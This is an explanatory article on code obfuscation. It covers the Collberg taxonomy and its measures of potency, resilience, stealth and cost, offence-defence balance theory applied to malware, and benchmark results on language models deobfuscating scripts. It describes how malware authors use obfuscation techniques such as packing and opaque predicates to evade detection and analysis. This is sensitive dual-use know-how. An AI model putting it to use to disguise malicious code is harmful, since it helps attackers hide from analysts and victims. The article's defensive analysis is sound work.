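# Does AI deobfuscation of malware favour defenders or attackers?

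## What is code obfuscation, and how is its strength measured?

Code obfuscation changes a program so that it is harder to understand but still does the same thing. Software companies use it to hide how their products work from rivals and pirates. Malware is software built to steal, spy, extort or destroy, and its authors use obfuscation to hide what it does from security analysts and antivirus products. Deobfuscation means recovering a readable account of what an obfuscated program does. People have done this by hand since the 1990s, using specialised tools. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do a good part of it, so it matters more than before who gains when obfuscated code becomes easier to read.

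### How analysts study a program

Most programs reach their users as binaries, the compiled form that a processor runs. Compilation discards much of what makes source code readable, including the comments and usually the names the programmer chose. Reverse engineering means figuring out how a program works without its source code. The basic tools are the disassembler, which turns bytes into a list of processor instructions, and the decompiler, which produces approximate source code in a language such as C.

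Static analysis means studying a program without running it. It can cover the whole program, including parts that would run only on a certain date or machine, and carries no risk of infection. Dynamic analysis means running or emulating the program and watching what it does, often inside a sealed-off test machine (a sandbox) or under a debugger, which lets the analyst stop the program at any instruction and inspect its memory. This gets past much of the disguise, because the program has to do its real work at some point, but it shows only the paths the program took during that run. Some malware checks for a sandbox or debugger and does nothing if it finds one. In practice analysts alternate between the two methods, as Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues describe in *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, a 2026 workshop paper, and revise their guesses about the program at each turn.

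Automatic defences are split the same way. Signature detection recognises malware by known patterns in its code, such as a run of bytes. It is fast and raises few false alarms, but a file with altered bytes may no longer match. Behavioural detection recognises malware by what it does when it runs, such as encrypting thousands of documents within a minute. Obfuscation doesn't change a program's main behaviour, so it weakens signature detection and static analysis most. Analysts also look for indicators of compromise, which are traces that reveal an attack, such as a server address or a file fingerprint. Extracting these is often the most urgent task because other organisations can immediately search their own networks for them.

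### Why honest developers and criminals both hide code

Software vendors have legitimate reasons to use obfuscation. It helps them protect cryptographic keys inside their products, stop customers from removing copy protection, and prevent cheating in online games, according to *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, a survey of 571 papers by De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2023). In all these cases the attacker owns the computer on which the program runs and can inspect or alter anything in it, which specialists call a "man-at-the-end" attack. No practical protection holds out forever against such an attacker, so vendors try to make breaking the software cost attackers more than they gain.

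Malware authors also use obfuscation to hinder people who analyse their code. According to De Sutter and colleagues, they need to delay analysis and detection until the malware has earned enough money or caused enough damage. Malware and commercial software protection use many of the same techniques, so obfuscation does not prove that a program is malicious. Papers on commercial protection call the person who reads the code the "attacker" and the person who hides it the "defender", but with malware, the person reading the code is the defender.

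### The 1997 taxonomy

*A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1997), a technical report from the University of Auckland, supplied the standard vocabulary for comparing ways of obfuscating code. It focuses on Java, then a new language, whose programs travel over the Internet as bytecode. Bytecode is an intermediate form that keeps virtually all the information in the source and is easy to decompile. Collberg and colleagues describe a game between Alice, a small developer, and Bob, a rival who wants the algorithms in her product. Bob needs only a version of the code that he and his programmers can understand, not Alice's original source.

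An obfuscating transformation, by their definition, turns a program P into a program P′ with the same observable behaviour. If P finishes normally, P′ must also finish and produce the same output. If P crashes or never ends, this requirement does not apply. P′ may be slower or larger than P. It may also create files or send messages that P did not, as long as the user does not experience these side effects.

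The taxonomy sorts transformations into four families.

Layout transformations remove formatting, comments and meaningful names, which help people read the code but don't affect how the program runs. For example, they might rename a variable from "monthly_total" to "v7".

Data transformations change how a program stores and groups its values. For example, a loop might have a counter i that starts at 1, and stop when i reaches 1,000. An obfuscator can store 8i + 3 instead of i, so the counter starts at 11, rises by 8 each time, and stops the loop when it reaches 8,003. Wherever the program needs the true value, it subtracts 3 and divides by 8. Other data transformations split one variable into several, merge several into one, or change the shape of an array.

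Control transformations hide the order and structure of a program's steps. Most of them depend on opaque predicates, which are yes-or-no tests whose outcome the obfuscator knows in advance but a reader has to work out. For example, x² never equals 7y² − 1 when x and y are whole numbers, because a square divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4, while 7y² − 1 always leaves 6. A branch that runs only if the two are equal will never run, so the obfuscator can fill it with plausible but meaningless code. Collberg and colleagues think of the result as a bogus program embedded in a real one, so deobfuscation means telling the two apart.

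Preventive transformations target the analyst's tools. For example, HoseMocha, a utility from early 1997, inserted extra instructions after every return statement in a Java program. These instructions did not change what the program did, but they crashed a decompiler named Mocha.

### Potency

Potency is the degree to which a transformation confuses a human reader. Nobody can read confusion off a dial, so Collberg and colleagues borrowed from software engineering, where researchers had spent two decades devising complexity measures to help programmers keep their code readable. One such measure counts operators and operands, another counts branches, and others follow the depth of nesting or the flow of data between parts of a program. An obfuscator's job is to drive up the numbers that a careful programmer keeps down. If E(P) is the complexity of the original program by one of these measures,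 and E(P′) that of the obfuscated version, then

potency = E(P′)/E(P) − 1

and a transformation counts as potent if the result is above zero.

Suppose a function calculates a parcel's postage by using three weight tests to sort it into one of four price bands. The branch measure, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of such tests plus one, so E(P) is 4. An obfuscator then adds eight more tests, all opaque predicates that never change the price. The function now has eleven tests, so E(P′) is 12 and the potency is 12/4 − 1 = 2, which means the added complexity is twice the original.

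The potency figure depends on the choice of measure. If the same change only doubles the number of operators and operands, its potency by that count is 1. Collberg and colleagues deliberately left the choice open and rated their own catalogue on a rough scale of low, medium and high. They also noted a case where the formula misleads. Flattening a two-dimensional array into a single row seems to lower the measured complexity of the data, which would make the potency negative. Yet it removes a real clue, because the programmer presumably chose two dimensions for a reason.

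### Resilience

High potency is easy to achieve and may give little protection. If the eight extra tests in the postage function all check whether 5 equals 2, a simple program can find and delete them, and the complexity falls back to 4. Resilience measures how well a transformation holds up against such an automatic deobfuscator. Collberg and colleagues build it from programmer effort, which is the time someone needs to write a deobfuscator that can reduce the transformation's potency, and deobfuscator effort, which is the running time and memory that the deobfuscator needs.

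They estimate programmer effort from how much of the program the transformation affects, since a countermeasure is easier to write for a change to a few lines than for a change to a whole program. The scale runs from changes within a single straight run of instructions, through changes to one procedure and changes that span several procedures, up to changes in how threads interact. Deobfuscator effort has only two levels, depending on whether the tool's running time grows polynomially with the size of the program, which is usually manageable, or exponentially, which soon becomes unmanageable. Together, these give a resilience rating of trivial, weak, strong or full. For example, a change to a few neighbouring instructions that a fast tool can undo has trivial resilience, while one that involves several threads and takes exponential time to undo has full resilience.

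A fifth rating, "one-way", covers transformations that destroy information, such as deleting comments or replacing names. No tool can compute the originals from the obfuscated program.

Ideally, obfuscation would be easy to apply and hard to undo, like encryption without the key. Collberg and colleagues thought they could come close with opaque predicates that depend on pointers, the references a program uses to find data in memory. Such predicates are quick to write, but working out exactly which pointers can lead to the same place is, in general, NP-hard or even undecidable. These are worst-case results, however, and the researchers acknowledge that fast, imprecise methods solve some instances. They also describe a cruder attack, in which the analyst runs the program many times and suspects that any test that always gives the same result is fake. This can cast suspicion on genuine tests,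 such as one for a leap year, which also gives the same answer nearly every time.

### Stealth and cost

The 1997 report had three measures: potency, resilience and cost. Collberg, Thomborson and Low (1998) added stealth in *Manufacturing Cheap, Resilient, and Stealthy Opaque Constructs*, pointing out that a transformation can defeat every tool and still be obvious to a person. Their example is a test of whether some 512-bit number is prime. A deobfuscator may be unable to determine the answer, but in most programs the test sticks out "like a sore thumb". Stealth is the degree to which the added code blends in with its surroundings, so it varies from program to program. A prime-number test would not look unusual in a cryptographic library. Stealth matters especially for malware, because an odd-looking construction can itself serve as a signature.

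Cost is the extra running time and memory that the obfuscated program needs, rated on a four-step scale. A "free" transformation adds a fixed amount, whatever the size of the job, and a "cheap" one adds an amount proportional to that size. A "costly" one adds an amount that grows as a higher power of the size, and a "dear" one adds an amount that grows exponentially. Cost also depends on where the added code runs. A single extra instruction adds almost no running time at the start of a program, but a great deal inside a loop that runs a million times.

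The table shows some of the ratings that Collberg and colleagues assigned. These ratings are their own judgements and are not based on experiments with readers or tools.

| Transformation | Family | Potency | Resilience | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove comments | Layout | High | One-way | Free |
| Scramble names | Layout | Medium | One-way | Free |
| Merge variables | Data | Low | Weak | Free |
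| Unroll a loop (write out its repetitions) | Control | Low | Weak | Cheap |
| Split work into parallel threads | Control | High | Strong | Costly |
| Interpret the code through a made-up machine | Control | High | Strong | Costly |
| Crash a known decompiler (HoseMocha) | Preventive | Low | Trivial | Free |

Later research did little to replace judgement with measurement. De Sutter and colleagues found broad agreement that the four qualities matter, but no agreed way to quantify potency, resilience or stealth. Of the 495 papers in their survey that worked with implemented protections, 245 measured cost, 199 potency, 122 resilience and 73 stealth. A quarter of the 495 measured no form of strength. Only 20 of all 571 papers surveyed reported experiments in which people worked with protected code. Most of those used students or small programs, and only five papers had sessions that lasted a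 working day or longer. There is therefore little evidence for the potency formula's basic assumption that code with a higher complexity score confuses people more. Of 47 papers on hiding malware, 30 checked whether detectors still caught the disguised samples, and only three measured resilience. De Sutter and colleagues attribute this to malware authors caring more about avoiding detection than about what a determined analyst can recover afterwards.

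### Four techniques in common use

Test results since 1997 often name four obfuscation techniques. Packing compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small routine that restores it in memory each time the program runs. Control-flow flattening splits a program's loops and branches into separate blocks and adds a central dispatcher that chooses which block runs next. Mixed Boolean-arithmetic replaces a simple calculation with a longer, equivalent formula that combines ordinary arithmetic with operations on individual bits. Virtualisation translates part of a program into the instruction set of an invented processor and adds an interpreter for those instructions to the program.

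In their 1997 catalogue, Collberg and colleagues call virtualisation "table interpretation" and rank it among the most effective transformations, but also among those that slow a program the most. Each layer of interpretation makes the code about ten times slower, so they advise keeping it for small sections that need strong protection. Packing has a weakness that they identified in software encryption generally. The processor can run only the restored code, so an analyst who controls the machine can wait until the code is restored and copy it from memory.

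Real products and malware often combine several of these techniques, but academic studies have mostly tested them one at a time. Many of the samples in those studies come from two free tools: Tigress, from Collberg's research team, and OLLVM, which is based on the LLVM compiler. De Sutter and colleagues found very few tests of advanced commercial protectors, partly because the licences forbid independent researchers to evaluate them and publish the results. Results on Tigress or OLLVM samples may therefore be a poor guide to the strongest protection on the market.

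### Why perfect obfuscation is impossible

The obfuscation described so far makes code tedious to understand. Cryptographers have sought obfuscation that would be as infeasible to undo as good encryption. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) explains this goal using a program that contains a credit card number. If the program prints the number whenever someone types in 0, no obfuscator can hide it, because the obfuscated program must still print it. If the number is in a comment that has no effect on the output, a good obfuscator should hide it completely. More generally, a "virtual black-box" obfuscator would produce code that reveals nothing beyond what a person could learn by feeding the program inputs and watching the outputs. Formally, for every efficient attacker who has the obfuscated code, there must be an efficient simulator that has access only to the program's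 inputs and outputs, but produces results that no efficient test can distinguish from the attacker's.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can hide everything about every program except its inputs and outputs (full version: *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, 2012). They constructed programs whose source code anyone can recover from any equivalent version, however scrambled, but nobody can recover efficiently from inputs and outputs alone. Each program gives away its secret when its input is a program that behaves as it does. Anyone who has the code can run it on itself to get the secret, even if they cannot read the code, but this is not possible for someone who can only submit inputs and see outputs.

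The theorem rules out a compiler that works on every program and gives a very strong guarantee. It leaves open whether an obfuscator can protect some particular program well, and the programs in the proof are contrived. It also leaves room for weaker guarantees. The main candidate is indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees only that if two programs do the same thing, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart. In 2013 a group led by Sanjam Garg proposed a way to build it, and it proved useful for a wide range of cryptographic tasks. It was also highly impractical. Barak cites an early implementation that expanded a circuit of 16 logic gates to 31 gigabytes. Researchers have been trying to make it more efficient ever since, but Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* reports that in June 2026 Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain,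 conceded that a secure and usable version was still out of reach.

The theorem does not rule out practical obfuscation, which offers no such guarantee and only delays reverse engineering. Collberg and colleagues compared an obfuscated program to an encrypted document with a limited shelf life, safe only until someone builds a good enough deobfuscator. If a company issues a new release before that happens, whoever reverse-engineers the old one learns only the secrets of an outdated product. Similarly, a malware campaign that makes its money in a week only needs its obfuscation to last that long.

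Practical obfuscation has no proven minimum strength. In an informal essay on the theorem, Barak classes it as "fuzzy security", his term for schemes without a precise statement of what they protect against. Such schemes go through a familiar cycle in which someone builds one, an industry adopts it, somebody breaks it, and the designers adjust it and try again. Testing gives only limited assurance, because a scheme that has withstood every known attack may still fall to a new one. An obfuscation's practical strength always depends on the analysts and tools available at the time, so it can drop even if the obfuscated program stays the same.

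### Where language models fit

Language models are a change of that kind, and the 1997 measures do not clearly cover them. Potency concerns human readers and resilience concerns automatic tools. A model resembles a human reader in that it relies on names, comments and familiar programming habits, and can infer what a piece of code is for. But because it is software, it does not get bored, and an analyst can run a hundred copies of it overnight. Nishizaka and colleagues observe that many protections implicitly depend on human limits such as a small working memory and fatigue over long sessions. These limits may not apply to an agent, a language model that uses tools such as disassemblers and debuggers and takes many steps towards a goal by itself.

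Two of the old ratings look doubtful as a result. Scrambled names earned the top grade for resilience because no tool can restore the originals. But Bob can do without the originals if a model infers from the surrounding code that "v7" holds a monthly total. The other doubtful rating is programmer effort, which assumes that somebody must write a new deobfuscator for each new kind of transformation. An analyst can instead try a general-purpose model on a transformation for which nobody has built a tool. If the model succeeds, the programmer effort shrinks to the time it takes to instruct the model and check its answer. The other part of resilience, the deobfuscator's effort, remains as the cost of computing time.

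Early results are mixed on how far this goes. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ask whether traditional obfuscation still works against models. They found that the two best of the seven models they tested could correctly translate about 90 per cent of short obfuscated programs into another language. In *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026), however, the models performed worse as the experimenters layered more transformations.

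Researchers had already begun to revise the definitions for other reasons. Collberg later dropped the division between people and tools. In his revised version, "potency 2.0", a transformation is potent if it makes at least one analysis harder and none easier. De Sutter and colleagues, who considered the original split unsatisfactory, define potency as how much a protection hampers a particular analysis of what it protects, whether a person or a machine does the analysis. They reserve the term resilience for attacks on the protection itself. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) still describes potency as a change in program complexity, even though language models analyse the code in its experiments. Under De Sutter and colleagues' definition, a complexity score cannot establish potency. Flattening might have high potency against a student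 with a decompiler but low potency against a given model, and the only way to find out is to test that model on flattened code.

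## What would it mean for obfuscation to favour attackers or defenders?

A language model that makes obfuscated code easier to read may benefit people who defend computers or people who attack them. Scholars of war study a similar problem, the offence-defence balance, which is how the cost of a successful attack compares with the cost of preventing one. They developed the idea for armies fighting over territory, so it needs some adjustment to fit malware.

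### From armies to computer networks

In 1978, the political scientist Robert Jervis made the offence-defence balance central to his theory of the security dilemma, in which a country arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel less safe, and they arm too. The dilemma gets worse when attack is easier than defence, because everyone has more to fear and more reason to strike first. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, note that Jervis's idea covered both how much each side gets for its spending and the advantage of moving first. Most later scholars considered only how much each side gets for its spending.

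*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome defences worth $1 million, the ratio is 3 and the defender has the advantage. If the attacker needs only $200,000, the ratio is 0.2 and the attacker has the advantage. (Garfinkel and Dafoe invert the ratio, so for them a larger number means an easier attack.) The ratio applies to one level of defensive spending, so an attacker who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences does not necessarily need $6 million to overcome $2 million.

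In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University disputes the belief, common among policymakers and analysts, that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. She argues that any measure of the balance must include what an operation is worth to each side as well as what it costs. In her view, the costs depend mainly on how well people and organisations manage complicated technology, and on how complicated their goals are. Breaking into a network is fairly simple, but sabotaging a factory through its computers is harder because the attacker must also know how the machinery works.

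Slayton's test case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant in 2010. Her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) puts the attackers' costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran's in the tens of millions. Her summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, says the operation delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. Both sides seem to have valued that programme at around $10 billion a year, so neither had much reason to worry about the cost. Slayton's estimates are rough, and Stuxnet was not a typical attack. She uses it to show that one can judge the balance between attack and defence only for specific operations between specific adversaries with specific goals, not for cyberspace as a whole.

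The same caution applies to obfuscation. An intelligence agency that hides one program on a foreign ministry's network may use the same techniques as a gang that sends a password stealer to a million people. But the agency wants its program to stay hidden for years, while the gang may need only a few days.

Most of the cost of Stuxnet, for both attackers and defenders, was skilled labour rather than technology, and AI can replace some skilled labour. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations with weaker security, warns that this could lead to far more attacks, because most stages of an attack used to require skilled people. According to an essay in Lawfare, automation will probably matter least when state hackers attack large, wealthy organisations, which have more data to train their defensive AI. The two sources could both be right because they concern different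 victims.

The broadest review of AI's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders is *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* by Andrew Lohn (2025) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Lohn collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage, nine for a defender's, and 48 other claims about cyber conflict, then considered how AI might alter each one. He found no single answer and calls his assessments preliminary. One difficulty is that the balance can refer to money, damage, political pressure or inconvenience, and AI may affect these in different directions. In a shorter policy brief, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considers what would happen if AI made all cyber activity much cheaper. Defenders might gain more because they spend more, or attackers might use their savings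 to attack more often.

Lohn lists reverse engineering among the slow tasks that AI could speed up for both sides. He also sees an advantage for defenders, who can run large models on their own servers, while an attacker inside someone else's network must limit their use of computing power or risk discovery. This advantage only partly applies to obfuscation, because malware authors can disguise their code on their own machines before sending it.

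### What happens when both sides can do more

If AI makes both hiding and reading cheaper, the effect resembles a rise in spending on both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such a rise can change the balance even if the two sides stay level. Their main cyber example is the hunt for zero days, which are software flaws that the developers do not yet know about. Suppose a system has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them while the defender finds and fixes D, each searching at random. The number of flaws left for the attacker to use is, on average,

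usable flaws = A × (N − D)/N

If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. This rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten. So as both sides get better at finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern: full protection at any one point defeats an attack there, a defender with enough resources can protect every point, a defender with fewer resources leaves some gaps, and a single gap is enough for a worthwhile attack.

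Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition that a defender can protect every point. Suppose every missile will hit its target unless an interceptor stops it, and each interceptor works 90 per cent of the time. If 100 missiles face 100 interceptors, about ten get through, and if 1,000 face 1,000, about 100 do. When both sides spend more, more missiles hit, unless the defender can somehow deploy enough interceptors to cover the whole sky.

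Garfinkel and Dafoe don't discuss malware variants, which are altered copies of the same malicious program, but their models suggest two possibilities. A piece of software has a limited number of flaws, whereas an obfuscator can keep producing variants indefinitely. If defenders must read every variant separately, variants behave like missiles, and a tenfold increase in both hiding and reading lets ten times as many through. But if one reading reveals something that thousands of variants share, such as the server they connect to, defenders have far fewer things to cover and may be able to cover them all.

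### When publishing a method helps defenders

Once researchers publish a way to undo obfuscation, both attackers and defenders can use it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines which side benefits more from published knowledge. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. Publication therefore makes the most difference to attackers of middling ability, who can use a discovery but could not have made it. Defenders benefit more if a good remedy exists, many people work on finding it, and it spreads easily.

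Software flaws usually do well by these criteria, because developers can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates deliver it to users. Locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers should not simply adopt computer security's habit of open disclosure, because many misuses of AI have no easy fix.

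They also point out that defensive knowledge can help attackers. The developers of Grover, a language model that writes fake news, built a detector. When they used it to filter Grover's output, the articles that passed were harder to detect afterwards. Something similar could happen with a public deobfuscator. Analysts could start using it immediately, without waiting for millions of people to update anything, but malware authors could also test their code against it and keep changing the obfuscation until the tool fails. Publication would help defenders most if the tool is hard to evade, or if its developers can improve it faster than malware authors adapt.

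### Who hides and who reads

Everything so far assumes that the attacker hides the code and the defender reads it. That is true of malware, but in other cases the roles are reversed.

| Code | Who hides it | Who wants to read it | Who gains from cheaper reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Attacker | Security analyst | Mainly defenders |
| Commercial software | Vendor | Pirate, cheat or thief of trade secrets | Mainly attackers |
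| Security product | Vendor | Malware author looking for blind spots | Mainly attackers |
| Security patch | Vendor | Attacker looking for the flaw it fixes | Mainly attackers |

A patch differs from the other cases because the vendor may not have obfuscated it. An attacker who compares the old and new versions still has to read compiled code, though, and a model that reads it well can shorten the work. The roles in the last column are marked "mainly" because they are not entirely fixed. Independent researchers also take commercial products apart to find and report flaws, and criminals may read each other's malware to copy it.

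The research literature makes this harder to follow. Work on commercial software protection calls the person trying to read the code "the attacker", and that habit can carry over to work that also covers malware, such as De Sutter and colleagues' survey. In those terms, a hospital's security analyst who unpacks ransomware is attacking it. A result such as "attackers recovered 90 per cent of the protected programs" is bad news for a games company but good for that analyst. The safest approach is to ask who wrote the code and who is trying to read it.

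### A simple cost account

A rough account of costs shows why cheaper reading can help defenders a great deal even if hiding remains cheaper. The attacker pays a fixed cost F to build or buy an obfuscation tool, then a further cost v for each new variant. For n variants,

cost of hiding = F + n × v

Defenders don't need to read every variant. Automatic tools catch many of them, and others never reach anyone. Let s be the share that somebody has to read, r the cost of one reading, and g the number of such variants that one reading deals with. Then

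cost of reading = n × s × r / g

The numbers below are invented. A gang pays $10,000 for a tool and $1 for each of 10,000 variants. Defenders must read 2 per cent of the variants, and each reading deals with only one variant. The cost of reading one then falls from $500 to $20.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gang's total cost of hiding | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Variants that defenders must read | 200 | 200 |
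| Cost of reading one variant | $500 | $20 |
| Defenders' total cost of reading | $100,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost to the gang of one more variant | $1 | $1 |
| Average cost to defenders of one more variant | $10 | $0.40 |

Defenders spend five times as much as the gang before the change and a fifth as much afterwards. Reading a variant still costs $20, while making one costs only $1, but defenders can afford this because 98 of every 100 variants need no reading. In this example, an extra variant costs both sides the same when a reading costs $50, which is v × g / s. When a reading costs less than that, each extra variant costs the gang more than it costs the defenders.

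The result depends as much on s and g as on the price of a reading. If the gang improves its disguise so that 20 per cent of variants need reading, the defenders' bill rises from $4,000 to $40,000. If the disguise stays the same but each reading covers five variants, the bill falls from $4,000 to $800. If 30 companies don't share their findings and each reads the same samples, they spend $120,000 in total. A company that skips automatic filtering and sends all 10,000 variants to a model at $20 each spends $200,000.

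None of these quantities stays fixed for long. The gang can use AI too, which may lower F and v. Lohn observes that a simple defensive change can often make an attacker's tool useless, but the attacker can also rebuild it quickly, and AI could speed up both the change and the rebuilding. The price of reading may not keep falling either. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that AI has traditionally helped defenders but lists the growing cost of running the most capable models among the developments that could favour attackers.

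The account also leaves out what the attack earns, which Slayton considers essential. Suppose the gang makes $5,000 an hour until defenders have read its code and distributed protection. Reading takes ten hours and distribution takes five, so the gang makes $75,000. If a model cuts the reading to one hour, the gang makes $30,000, which is still more than the $20,000 it spent on hiding the code. Even if reading were instant, the gang would make $25,000. To make this campaign unprofitable, defenders would have to distribute protection faster or stop the malware without reading it.

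### Understanding, detection and prevention

Understanding a malware sample, detecting it and preventing harm can each happen without the others, but reports on AI and malware often treat them as one achievement. Understanding a sample means correctly describing what it does, detecting it means recognising it as malicious, and preventing harm means that the victim keeps their files, money or secrets.

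Antivirus software can detect a program by its signature or behaviour even if nobody understands how the program works. An analyst who fully understands one sample can still miss the next if its author has changed the server address and everything else the analyst noted. Detection may also come too late, after data has been stolen, and a security team may overlook a genuine alert among hundreds of false ones.

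Defenders can also prevent harm without detecting or understanding the malware. Lohn gives the example of a system that requires a person's confirmation before it deletes or encrypts critical files. This can stop ransomware however well it is obfuscated. Backups also limit the damage.

Understanding malware is still useful in itself, because it can reveal which data the attacker took, where else to look for the intruder, or a mistake in the encryption that lets victims recover their files. For others to benefit, someone has to turn the finding into a detection rule or a fix, and other organisations have to apply it. Lohn describes a similar delay with patches, which organisations often take much longer to install than developers take to write. Writing them has therefore not usually been the main problem. Organisations have some reason to be careful, since a faulty fix can cause the kind of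 outage it was supposed to prevent. Similarly, if a model wrongly describes a harmless program as malicious, the resulting rule could block that program on thousands of computers. Lohn thinks errors matter less to attackers, who can usually try again.

Tests of whether a model can recover readable code measure understanding, while most of the papers on hiding malware in De Sutter and colleagues' survey measured detection. Neither measures how much harm defenders prevented, so a model could double its score on a deobfuscation test without reducing victims' financial losses.

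### What researchers would need to measure

To settle the balance for a particular kind of attacker and defender, researchers would need to know:

- what a correct reading costs in money and time, including failed attempts and the work of checking the answer;
- what attackers pay for an obfuscation tool and for each new variant, with and without AI;
- what share of variants gets past automatic defences, so that somebody has to read them;
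- how many other variants one reading exposes, and how soon malware authors change whatever gave them away;
- how long a finding takes to reach other organisations and protect them;
- how often a mistaken reading leads to a false alarm or a harmful fix;
- how much attackers earn, and victims lose, before protection arrives;
- how much attackers gain from reading vendors' products and patches.

The cost of reading is the easiest to measure, because researchers can give a model a set of programs and total the charges. Attackers' costs are much harder to establish. Lohn mentions cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million. Slayton says that successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts and that companies often have reasons not to disclose breaches. She once asked an organiser of the US National Security Agency's cyber defence exercise how many attempts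 a successful break-in took. The organisers had not counted, because keeping records would have distracted the participants. Security companies are better placed to know how many variants get past automatic tools and how quickly protection spreads, but they sell the products those figures would help to judge.

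## How well do language models undo obfuscation in controlled tests?

In a controlled test of deobfuscation, researchers obfuscate a program they understand and give a model only the obfuscated version. They can check the model's answer against the original, which analysts can seldom do with malware found in the wild. Scores have risen fast. The leading models of early 2025 could not recover a 15-line function obfuscated with three common transformations. By autumn 2026, the best model was solving most of a set of programs about a thousand times longer, many of them heavily protected. Scores also depend on how strictly researchers mark the answers and on whether the model can run tools or only read the code.

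### How researchers mark an answer

The easiest check is whether the output parses, meaning it follows the grammar of its programming language. One missing bracket is enough to fail. A harder check is whether the recovered program behaves like the original. Researchers run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results. Any mismatch proves that the recovered version is wrong, but even if every result matches, the programs could still differ on an input nobody tried.

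Researchers also measure how far complexity falls, often with formulas that Maurice Halstead devised in the 1970s. These count operators, such as plus signs, and operands, which are the variables and constants that operators act on. For example, (j − 3)/8 has two operators and three operands, so its length is 5. If a model works out that the expression is just a disguised counter and writes i instead, the length falls to 1. A more elaborate formula estimates the mental effort of reading the code:

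effort = (n₁/2) × (N₂/n₂) × N × log₂(n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of distinct operators and operands, N₂ is the total number of operands, and N is the total number of operators and operands combined. The formula does not account for meaning, so a model can lower the figure by deleting half the program.

Some researchers compare the wording of the recovered code with the original, using scores such as BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that two texts share. Others ask the model only for an indicator of compromise, such as a server address. That answer is easy to mark, but a model may find the address without understanding anything else in the program.

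### Why a readable answer can be wrong

Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi (2025), in *Deconstructing Obfuscation*, recorded several answers that looked convincing and were wrong. Their test function does one of four calculations, depending on the remainder when its input n is divided by 4. If there is no remainder, the function should calculate

(n OR K) × (n XOR 2)

where K is a fixed number. OR and XOR work on the individual bits of two numbers. OR gives a 1 wherever either number has a 1, and XOR gives a 1 wherever exactly one of them does. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at first returned

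(n OR K) × ((n OR K) XOR 2)

Both lines parse, and a tired reader might miss the difference. With small values such as n = 4 and K = 3, the original gives 7 × 6 = 42 and the model's version gives 7 × 5 = 35.

GPT-4o went wrong in another way. The obfuscator had added a test of whether x(x − 1) is even, which is always true because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. GPT-4o at first treated it as a test that might fail. Its final answer was a short, tidy program that left out all the arithmetic. The function for the main calculation contained only a comment that the real operations happen there. A complexity formula would still give this answer a very good score.

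### Scripts

Scripts are the easier case because they reach the victim's computer as text and don't have to be decompiled first. In 2024 Patsakis and colleagues tested language models on obfuscated scripts from Emotet, a long-running malware family. According to the summary in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador, 2026), the models could not remove every layer of obfuscation, but they uncovered hidden strings and simplified the structure, which made them useful assistants to a human analyst.

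A case study of one malware family can't show how often models get things right. Chen, Jin and Lin (2025), in *JsDeObsBench*, built a much larger test for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. They took one working solution to each of 1,298 programming-contest problems, which come with test inputs and correct outputs. They then applied seven kinds of transformation to these solutions, alone and in combination, to produce 36,260 obfuscated programs, and compared six models, including GPT-4o, with two conventional deobfuscators.

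The models scored 1.72 times as high as the older tools on simplifying the code, and their output was also closer to the original wording. But on average 2.76 per cent of their answers did not parse, and 37.40 per cent failed the execution tests. The older tools, which apply fixed rules, rarely failed either check. An analyst who only wants the gist of a script may accept these errors, but one who wants to run the cleaned-up version can't rely on it. The models had the most trouble with hidden strings, and malware often keeps its server addresses in strings. Chen and colleagues also tried 4,515 malicious scripts, which the models again simplified well, but they had no originals to check those answers against.

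Morales and colleagues put an IP address, the number that identifies a computer on a network, into each of 336 harmless JavaScript programs. They made 12 disguised versions of each program and asked five models whether the file contained an address and, if so, what it was. Four of the models reported an address in every lightly disguised file. The light disguises included writing the address in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits, scrambling names, adding useless code and rearranging the program's structure. The fifth and weakest model, Cohere's Command-R7B, found no addresses in the rearranged programs.

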